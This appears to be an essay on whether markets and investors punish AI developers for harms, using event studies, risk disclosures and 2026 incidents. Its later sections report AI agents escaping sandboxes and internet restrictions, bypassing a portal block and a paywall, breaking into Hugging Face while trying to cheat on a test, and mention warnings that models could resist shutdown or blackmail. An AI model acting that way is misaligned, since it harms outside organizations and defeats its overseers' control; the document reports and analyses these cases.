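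*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies tell investors about their risks. It gives three examples of companies that took real action: Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in 2021, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. These changes followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not the companies' own disclosures. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, so backlash depends almost entirely on outsiders finding the fault.

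*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 disputes in which affected people, workers or campaigners made specific demands. Success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. It depended on a combination of factors, including whether people could trace a tangible harm to somebody, how visible their coalition was, whether the organization had an alternative to the system, and whether anyone could enforce a decision. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a company concedes, because putting the concession into practice is a separate stage, as the case of Grok's images illustrates.

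These studies draw on overlapping databases of press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A stronger test would be to take faults that independent testers found, including ones the press never reported, and check which ones the developers fixed.

### How quickly the anger fades

A common objection to market discipline is that the news cycle is too short for a scandal to do a company much harm. Attention on social media does move fast. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2019) reports that a leading Twitter hashtag stayed among the 50 most popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Usage can also recover quickly, as ChatGPT's mostly did within a day of the Pentagon announcement.

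A company loses much less revenue from a scandal if customers return quickly. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue loses 2 percent of its customers, and half of those still missing come back each month. It loses 2 percent of its revenue in the first month, 1 percent in the second, half a percent in the third, and so on, which adds up to 4 percent of one month's revenue, or about $67 million. If the same customers never returned, it would lose $400 million every year.

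How long a hashtag stays in use is a poor measure of how long people remember a controversy, and lawsuits and hearings can revive the story. Ofcom was still investigating X long after most people had stopped posting about Grok's pictures. Official attention lasts longer partly because the law requires regulators to complete the investigations they open.

Later sales are a better test of whether customers held the scandal over sexualized images against xAI. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that the share of firms in its data paying xAI held at less than 2 percent in February 2026, just after the scandal. In October, 6.3 percent paid SpaceXAI, as Grok's maker is now called, up 2.2 percentage points in one month. Kharazian describes SpaceXAI as the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data and attributes the growth to a good coding product and a popular consumer agent.

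The growth doesn't prove that the scandal did no harm to SpaceXAI's business. The company might have grown faster without it, and it had few business customers to lose in January. Ramp's figures also count American firms, while many of the people who objected to the pictures were individual users in other countries. Even so, SpaceXAI, whose chatbot had praised Hitler and produced undressed images of strangers, at least tripled its share of these firms in eight months. Any backlash from businesses was too small to stop its growth once it had a product they wanted.

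Investors also kept backing xAI during the scandal. On January 6, the day after Ofcom first contacted X, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), exceeding its $15 billion target. Most of the investors had probably committed their money before the outcry peaked.

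## Estimate what investors took off the price

The stock market prices a company continuously, while a private funding round like xAI's sets a price by negotiation once every few months. If investors expect a scandal to drive customers away, they should pay less for the company's shares the same day, long before any sales figures come out. An *event study* estimates how much of that fall the scandal caused.

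### How an event study works

Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the version that economists use in court. The analyst first picks the day on which investors learned the news. She then takes a period of ordinary trading before that day and estimates how the share usually moves with the wider market and its industry. From this she works out the return that the share would normally have had on the chosen day, and subtracts it from the actual one. With the market alone as the benchmark,

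abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return).

Here *b* is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and *a* is its average daily drift, which is close to zero. The remainder is the *abnormal return*, the part of the price movement that the market does not explain. Finally, she compares the abnormal return with the share's unexplained movements on ordinary days. An abnormal return more than about twice their typical size would occur by chance on roughly one day in 20.

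The best-known AI case is that of Alphabet, Google's parent company. On February 6, 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard with an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8. That day, Alphabet's Class A shares fell from $107.64 to $99.37, or 7.7 percent, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.1 percent.

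If Alphabet's shares usually move 1.2 percent for every 1 percent the index moves, and we ignore the drift, the market explains a fall of 1.3 percent. That leaves an abnormal return of −6.4 percent. Alphabet was worth about $1.4 trillion, so investors took nearly $90 billion off its value. If the shares' unexplained movements were typically 1.6 percent a day, this one was four times as large, and chance is a poor explanation.

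The result depends heavily on which days the analyst counts. Alphabet's shares fell another 4.4 percent on February 9, and including that day raises the abnormal loss to more than 9 percent. But the shares had risen 4.6 percent on February 7, so combining the 7th and 8th reduces the abnormal loss to 3.6 percent.

It is also unclear which news investors were reacting to. On February 7, Microsoft had shown a version of Bing built on an OpenAI model, and Google's presentation on the 8th disappointed many viewers. Investors may have cared less about the telescope error than about Google losing its lead in search. In that case, they were punishing Alphabet for being behind, which would give a company a reason to release its products sooner rather than check them better.

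The shares recovered within about three months. On May 11, the day after Google showed new AI products at its developer conference, they closed at $116.57, 8 percent above their price before the error, although the S&P 500 was slightly lower than in February. The recovery doesn't prove that investors had overreacted, because they may have been right about the damage and then received good news about something else. But anyone who held the shares until May lost nothing, which may be what managers remember.

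The fall in Alphabet's share price after Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures is even harder to date. The shares rose slightly in the week when the pictures spread and Google withdrew the feature. They fell 4.4 percent on the following Monday, February 26, 2024, when the S&P 500 fell 0.4 percent. Assuming the same sensitivity to the market as before, the abnormal return is zero or slightly positive for the week and −4 percent for the Monday. By March 18, the shares had more than made up the loss, helped by a report that Apple might build Gemini into the iPhone.

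The benchmark can mislead too, because news about one AI company often moves the share prices of others. Johannesson and colleagues point out that when Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. Suppose an AI disaster lowers the developer's shares by 7 percent and its industry's by 5 percent. An analyst who uses the industry as her benchmark, and assumes the developer's shares normally move in line with it, would report an abnormal loss of only 2 percent. If customers instead moved to rivals and the rivals' shares rose, she would overstate the loss.

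### From lost value to a reputational penalty

An abnormal return covers every cost that investors expect, including fines. To isolate the reputational penalty, the analyst subtracts the fines, damages and repair costs that investors could reasonably have foreseen. If the invented company worth $50 billion has an abnormal return of −6 percent, it loses $3 billion in value. If investors expect $1.2 billion in fines and damages and $400 million in repairs, $1.4 billion remains. This is an estimate of *s* × *V* in the deterrence condition, so *s* is about 2.8 percent.

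That remainder can include more than lost trust. If a company made money from the harmful behavior, for instance because flattery kept people subscribed, it loses that income when it has to stop, even if every customer forgives it. Alphabet had no obvious fines to subtract after Bard's error, so the whole $90 billion would count as a reputational penalty, although much of it may have come from investors' fear of Microsoft.

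The fall can also understate the loss, because investors may have expected trouble. If they already thought a $1 billion loss was 30 percent likely, the company's market value had already fallen by $300 million, and the scandal takes off only the other $700 million. This may help explain why Jiang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Whose Risks Count?*, found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. An event study also can't estimate *d*, the chance of discovery, because share prices can react only to news that has come out.

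### Why the averages are fragile

A single case may be a coincidence, so researchers average over many. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the most dramatic result for AI. Five US financial firms had an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04 percent after AI incidents, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 percent over three days. At that rate, the invented company, which stood to gain $200 million from a harmful choice, would lose $10.5 billion if the choice were discovered, so a 2 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter it.

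But an average over five firms can be far from the typical loss. Four firms that lost 5 percent each and one that lost 85 percent would also average 21 percent. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them. The incidents might have caused that weakness, but firms already in trouble may also be more likely to have their systems fail and their shares drop sharply.

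Researchers have studied cyberattacks for much longer than AI failures, and the two are similar in that a technical fault becomes public and customers have to decide whether to stay. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 attacks on US listed companies between 2012 and 2022. On average, a company lost $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. The loss was larger when influential outlets such as the *Financial Times* or CNN covered the attack, though those outlets probably choose the worst attacks to cover.

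A company's share price fell more after its first cyberattack than after later ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali think companies reorganize after the first attack, which restores investors' confidence. Investors may also have learned what to expect of the company. If so, an AI developer with a bad record has less to lose from its next scandal than one with a clean record.

Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, studied 119 North American companies over the same years and found an average abnormal return of about −0.89 percent over three days. This result was highly significant by the usual test, but it was no longer significant after they corrected the test for two known errors.

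One of these errors is to assume that a share is as calm during the event as it was before. News makes prices jump around, so a large movement in either direction is less surprising on such days. The other is to treat every attack as independent evidence. Companies that suffer cyberattacks tend to resemble each other, and one attack can move several of their shares. Suppose that a study has *N* events, that abnormal returns typically vary by σ, and that any two have an average correlation of ρ. The uncertainty of the average, its *standard error*, is then

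σ/√*N* × √(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

A correlation between returns that is too small to notice can make a firm finding doubtful. In an invented example with 200 events and a typical variation of 4 percent, independent returns give a standard error of 0.28 percent. An average loss of 0.89 percent is about three times that, which is above the usual threshold of two. If the returns have a correlation of 0.02, the standard error rises to 0.63 percent, and the same loss is 1.4 times the standard error.

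Celeny and colleagues' best estimate of the loss from cyberattacks is about the same size as in earlier studies, but less certain. Data breaches cost companies an average of 1.3 percent, or $1.9 billion, and companies in the health sector lost 5.21 percent, while ransomware, which locks a company out of its own files, had no detectable effect. An earlier study they review, by Campbell and colleagues, likewise found a clear loss only when the attackers reached confidential data. Another, by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, found that banks lost deposits after a breach and other companies lost sales, which is direct evidence of exit.

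### Whether it matters who was hurt

When attackers steal personal data, the victims are often the company's own customers. Two older studies suggest that this matters a great deal. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined US companies that had broken environmental law. Their shares lost about as much value as the companies faced in legal penalties, which left little or no loss to attribute to reputation. The victims of pollution are mostly neighbors, who may never have bought anything from the polluter.

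Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British financial firms that regulators had punished. At the time, regulators announced a case only after setting the penalty, so investors learned the fine that day and researchers did not have to guess what fine they expected. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine when a firm had wronged its customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had harmed third parties.

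Klein and Leffler's model would predict this pattern. Customers whom a bank has cheated expect it to cheat them again, so they leave or demand better terms. If they hear instead that the bank broke a rule protecting somebody else, they learn little about how it will treat them. If AI companies follow the same pattern, the market will heavily penalize a developer whose model leaks customers' files, while a developer whose model helps a criminal attack a hospital will mainly face whatever penalty the law imposes.

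Neither study covers AI, and the result might not carry over. AI developers depend on a small number of sought-after engineers, some of whom care about strangers and could quit over harm to them. An agent that ignores its limits when dealing with outsiders might also ignore them with the customer, so a fault that hurts a stranger may be evidence of a flaw in the product. Investors could take both into account. But in the two closest studies the market mostly didn't punish harm to outsiders, so the burden of proof is now on anyone who thinks it does.

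### Which harms companies tell investors about

Risk disclosures required by US law are another way to learn what companies expect to pay for. A company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable if it misleads investors. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Simeon Allmendinger and his co-authors, uses these disclosures to examine which AI harms managers treat as financial risks.

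The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. A language model sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses or disinformation. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. They then checked whether either report mentioned the incident's type of risk.

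Half of the incidents (950) were of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. Disclosure varied with the kind of harm. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, in which the AI made errors, broke down or came under attack. They had done so for 2 percent (4 of 169) of harms to society, meaning damage to the flow of information, to democracy or to the distribution of power.

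Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 illustrate the gap. In the first, Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings covered. The filings did not mention the type of risk in the second, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a danger to themselves. Of the 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety and limitations of AI systems, 245 matched passages that named only the company as a victim, such as through fines or lost revenue. Only 1 percent of incidents led to a change in the filing that referred to the particular product or harm.

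The gap also exists within companies, so differences in how much each company discloses don't fully explain it. Among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, the share of incidents whose risk type the company had already disclosed was 52 percentage points higher for system failures than for harms to society. At Alphabet, the shares were 66 percent and zero. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, the shares were 54 percent for system failures and 29 percent for harms to society, compared with the actual 62 and 1 percent.

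Disclosure has improved for harms whose victims can take action against the company. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85 percent of incidents that demeaned social groups, such as discrimination or toxic content. Since then, the figure has been 3 percent. For harms to society, it fell only from 99 to 96 percent. The researchers suggest that a person who suffers discrimination can complain, sue or stop using the service, while no particular person can claim compensation for damage to public debate. New rules in Europe and the release of ChatGPT came at about the same time, and their effects can't be separated in the data.

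This evidence shows what companies disclose, not what harms cost them. A company might not mention a harm because it expects to pay nothing for it, or it might expect to pay and fail to disclose that. The researchers lean toward the first explanation, which fits the studies by Karpoff and Armour and their colleagues. Company size may also matter, as Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed the relevant risk even when their systems had injured workers or failed users, perhaps because no single incident matters much to a company worth trillions of dollars.

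The language model's labels could also be wrong, although they agreed closely with a human's on 100 sampled incidents. The study's most important limit is that it excludes companies that were private at the time. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the most frequently named companies outside the sample.

Leaving information out of a filing can do harm, because disclosure to investors can change a company's conduct. The researchers cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators began including their safety records in financial reports. In that case, though, a law required the disclosure.

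### What Anthropic told its future shareholders

Anthropic had to make such disclosures for the first time in late October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages dealt with risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Unlike most filings in the study of 1,901 incidents, Anthropic's covers harms to society, including weapons, repression by authoritarian rulers and misinformation. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the prospectus also warns that models could resist being shut down or try to blackmail people. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) adds that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example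 of what autonomous models can do.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and business. That is close to the market argument itself. But the company added that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, even if Anthropic's models had caused no harm. A careful developer would then suffer for a careless one's mistake, as in Klein and Leffler's model when buyers can't tell firms apart.

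Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that losing even one of its few very large customers, which include SpaceX and Microsoft, could damage its prospects. Freedom Bunker (2026) calculates from the filing that metered use brought in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion. Metered customers can punish Anthropic without canceling, by sending fewer requests.

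Many of Anthropic's costs are fixed for years. If a company has $100 million in revenue and $90 million in costs that it can't cut, a 5 percent drop in customers' use lowers its revenue to $95 million and halves its profit, from $10 million to $5 million. Such a company can lose a much larger share of its profit than of its customers, so market pressure on it is stronger than the switching data alone would suggest.

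A company still can't lose more than it is worth, but the harm it causes might exceed that amount. Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident would be more than any single insurer could cover, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry could.

These warnings are weak evidence. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Listing a risk makes a company harder to sue for hiding it, so lawyers have good reason to be thorough. The warnings also include no estimate of probability or cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thought that Anthropic had played down the danger in its filing, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and understated how much it was willing to spend on safety so that it would look like a normal company. If so, Anthropic expected investors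 to see safety spending as a cost rather than an attraction.

### What the valuations rested on

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and they began trading on November 19, 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?* reports that they closed that day at $97.17, up 17 percent, while the Nasdaq index fell 2.3 percent. The difference between those returns is not a sound estimate of an abnormal return, because an event study needs a record of ordinary trading, which Anthropic's shares did not have, and because companies often set the offer price low to make sure the shares sell.

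Investors' estimates before the sale are more informative. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October that the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. After Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion. After the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4 percent on November 5, the range under discussion dropped to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion. The estimates therefore fell by hundreds of billions of dollars after financial news and a general fall in technology shares. The summer's cybersecurity incidents were already public when buyers made the $2 trillion estimates.

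The reported reasons to buy the shares also included Anthropic's finances. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October and more than 11,900 customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year, up from about 1,500 in 2025. Investors had to weigh these figures against an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and Goldman Sachs's forecast that Anthropic would not generate cash over a full year until 2030.

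thezvi's explanation of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter comes closest to a link with model behavior. Customers had disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had impressed people, and Fable's data retention problem had already put off some business customers. thezvi estimated from prediction markets that the revenue figure lowered Anthropic's value by only about 4 percent, because people already knew that its models had fallen behind. On this account, the market reacted to model behavior only as it concerned usefulness and the handling of customers' data.

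OpenAI's trouble raising money might look like a better example of investors punishing unsafe conduct. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in September the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the time of Anthropic's flotation, it had cut its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, lowering the valuation it sought by at least $150 billion, or about 11 percent. Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار* adds that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion by November 6, so the trouble was in raising the rest.

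Investors cited the price and OpenAI's losses. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion from its operations in one quarter, almost 24 times as much as Anthropic. Some backers also distrusted its revenue figures or resented how it had handled the negotiations. None of the reported reasons concerned what its models had done, and OpenAI set the higher target after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public. It also told investors that annualized revenue had grown 70 percent in the third quarter, the quarter of the attack.

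Investors may still have considered safety. They could have counted it as a regulatory or legal risk, and people who decline to invest don't always explain why. But if investors valued safety highly, we might expect them to pay more for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for each dollar of OpenAI's, since Anthropic had the better grade in the Future of Life Institute's index.

A crude comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations doesn't show a premium for safety. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 19 times its annualized revenue. OpenAI reportedly told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, so its $1.25 trillion valuation was 25 times revenue. But the two companies may not calculate revenue the same way, and OpenAI was struggling to find buyers at that price. Its forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year would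 bring the multiple down to 18. Any premium for safety is too small to detect given these differences.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, researchers can run an event study on its next serious incident and compare faults that hurt customers with faults that hurt other people. They will have to choose the benchmark carefully, because Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic's shares and Google about 13 percent. Those stakes also weaken competition a little, since Google recovers part of what it loses when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude.

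Shareholders will have limited power over Anthropic in any case. On the day of the flotation, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Surge on Nasdaq Debut Reaching 1.44 Trillion Cap*. The founders can keep or break that promise because together they control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors who think Anthropic is too careless or too careful can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

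## Examine harm to people who are not customers

In the studies of polluters and British financial firms, punishment for harming outsiders came mostly from the law rather than the market. A series of incidents in 2026 tests whether AI developers face stronger market discipline. During training and testing, agents from several companies entered computer systems that belonged to outside organizations. Ordinary customers could not have noticed anything because the agents were running inside the developers' own research operations, so if the market punished these intrusions, it could probably punish almost any misconduct.

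### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products and were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around that restriction, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data, all without being told to. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test, but the break-in didn't raise their scores. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used for internal research and never planned to release.

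A few weeks earlier, on June 18, another OpenAI agent had entered a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that its task was to find information about public spending on medicines. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

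Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered outside systems during tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four Anthropic models did so, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, and that one of them reached a person's private data. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

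The known damage was small, so we can't tell from these incidents how customers would react to a disaster. But customers who cared about strangers still had a reason to respond, because the same fault could cause much more harm in a more capable agent. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot".

### When each side found out

The developers' own systems held most of the evidence, so the public learned of these incidents late and in an irregular order.

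| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the company knew | When the victim heard from the company | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 20 | July 21 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents on US government sites | Summer | No public date | No public date | September 25 |
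| Anthropic models in security tests | From April | No public date | No public date | July 30, with more detail on October 26 |
| Google's Gemini in a security test | May | No public date | No public date | September, when Google confirmed a newspaper report |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. But it didn't know whose agents were responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement. In the deterrence condition, *d* covers both whether outsiders notice the behavior and whether they trace it to a company. Hugging Face managed the first step alone, and OpenAI completed the second by coming forward a day after its investigators made the connection. Law enforcement might eventually have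 traced the attack, but how likely that was is unknown.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant the May incident was, and the tests restarted within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

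The Australian intrusion took much longer to detect and disclose. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed nothing for 84 days. OpenAI found the intrusion only because it began reviewing its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face incident. It had recorded the intrusion internally by August 12 but waited 29 more days to tell the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later accepted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

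The notice was an email to an inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents the government released on November 23, shows that the prime minister's office heard about it only on September 19. The day before, the agency's head of cybersecurity had written that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A victim has its own reputation to protect, so both sides may prefer silence, and the developer's customers may learn nothing even when the developer tells the victim promptly.

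Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Suppose that each of 100 victims has only a 2 percent chance of noticing an intrusion and tracing it to the developer. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one victim succeeds is

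1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

A developer whose agents misbehave often will therefore probably be exposed eventually, even if each victim is almost helpless. With only five victims, the chance of exposure would be under 10 percent. Something like this happened in 2026, when one alert victim prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare case.

Independent researchers can also raise the odds. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this account.

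### What happened to OpenAI's business

August was the first full month in which customers could react to OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. Ramp's payment data cover the months before and after it. The September and October figures below come from Ramp and Kharazian. The August figures, and the July figure for all AI suppliers, follow from the monthly changes they report.

| Month | Firms paying OpenAI | Firms paying for any AI | OpenAI's customers as a share of firms paying for AI |
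|---|---|---|---|
| July | 39.7% | 54.9% | 72% |
| August | 39.5% | 55.3% | 71% |
| September | 40.6% | 55.9% | 73% |
| October | 40.6% | 56.8% | 71% |

OpenAI's share of firms hardly changed in August, then rose by 1.1 percentage points in September, when the Medicare intrusion and several other incidents became public.

OpenAI's revenue grew too. Newcomer put its annualized revenue above $40 billion in September, and the company reportedly told investors in October that the figure was $50 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September, but that was probably too high, because OpenAI had forecast that level for the end of the year.

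OpenAI could still have lost customers over the scandal without these figures showing it. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and a better product can win more customers than a scandal drives away. Earlier products may have helped too. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported in August that Kharazian thought the appeal of OpenAI's latest products to developers might explain signs of a recovery. That explanation doesn't involve the agents' conduct.

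The market was also growing, so the last column of the table shows OpenAI's share among firms that pay for any AI. That share was less than one percentage point lower in October than in July. However, Kitson puts the July share at nearly 56 percent of all AI customers, which would turn the fall into a small rise.

Contracts might keep customers from leaving until renewal, though the businesses that spoke to Kharazian didn't find the terms restrictive. A more serious problem is that Ramp's series counts firms, not spending, so a few very large buyers could have cut back sharply without changing it.

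Ramp recorded almost no growth in spending on tokens in August and September, just after the Hugging Face attack. Ramp attributes the stall mainly to falling prices, although a reputational penalty might look similar, and customers used more tokens over the same period. In October, spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1 percent while the average price across suppliers fell 21 percent. If OpenAI's own prices fell by as much, its customers used about 29 percent more tokens than in September, which firms that had lost trust in OpenAI would be unlikely to do.

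Growth this fast can still hide a large loss of revenue. OpenAI reported 70 percent growth for the third quarter, or almost 0.6 percent a day. If the scandal permanently cost it 2 percent of $40 billion in annual revenue, it would lose $800 million a year, but growth at that rate would replace the loss in about three and a half days. Nobody could detect such a loss in monthly data without a good estimate of how OpenAI would have grown anyway.

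Australia offers a better comparison. The Medicare story was national news there from September 24, but it probably got less attention in similar countries. If Australian firms care how a supplier treats outsiders, OpenAI should have done worse with them after that date than with firms in countries such as Canada or New Zealand. Ramp's data covers only American businesses, but OpenAI and the card companies have the data to check this.

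### What customers did instead of leaving

There seem to be no public reports of a named customer leaving OpenAI or demanding new terms because of these incidents. Large buyers often negotiate in private, so some may have asked for assurances. Buyers did pay attention. Six days after OpenAI's admission, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed. The paper was for security leaders at companies that run AI agents. Preparing to use agents more safely is a sensible response, but it doesn't reduce the developer's revenue.

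Some customers may even have bought more. Startup founders told Newcomer in September that they saw the incidents as a cybersecurity problem, and the leading models are very good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the cloud company Modal, praised the models' abilities and said his firm used them to partly replace expensive security consultants, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into an application that one of Modal's customers hosted there, on their way to Hugging Face.

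Newcomer noted the irony that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from selling defenses against dangers their own models had demonstrated. In the deterrence condition, such sales reduce *s*, and could make it negative if they exceed the business lost to distrust. The sales might have grown just as fast without the attack, since Anthropic's Mythos had set off a rush for security tools in the spring. A handful of founders is too few to show whether the attack increased sales. But their companies are among the technology startups that provide much of the developers' revenue, so their moral indifference to the intrusions is still some evidence.

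Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. That is a fair judgment, but an accidental intrusion can do as much damage as a deliberate one.

### Why leaving had no clear destination

The obvious alternatives for a customer who wanted to leave OpenAI on principle were Claude and Gemini, but Anthropic and Google had also run tests in which their models entered other organizations' systems. On October 25, Anthropic disclosed another case, in which Claude had bypassed a paywall without anyone's authorization to reach voter counts in the state of Georgia. The counts were public, but the paywall's owner presumably wanted to be paid for access to them.

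The customer can't use the published numbers to choose the supplier whose agents do this least often, because the numbers also depend on how hard each company searches. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a company that searches that widely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents. One searches hard and finds and reports 90, while the other finds and reports 10. A customer who moves to the second developer because it reported fewer incidents rewards it for searching less.

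The customer's departure would not make the victims safer either. Hugging Face was exposed to the agents of every developer that ran such tests, regardless of which developer other companies paid. Only an improvement across the industry would have protected it, and no individual customer could bring that about.

### What the companies stopped doing

Both OpenAI and Anthropic restrained themselves, at some cost. After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It also put more computing power into monitoring its agents.

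In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported them to the software's maintainers. One of these disclosures directly benefited people who are not OpenAI customers, because the flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use.

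The *Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks. By December, customers were using its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision meant skipping one version and a delay of some weeks.

By the end of August, Anthropic had suspended some of its security tests and riskier kinds of training. It disclosed in its October filing that it had also delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. A stolen model could endanger people who are not its customers, but the model is also Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company had good reason to wait even if it cared only about itself.

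Such delays can be expensive. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to a developer's revenue, and an 11-day pause in training delays its release by as long, the developer loses about $300 million in revenue. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and cause the company to fall behind its competitors.

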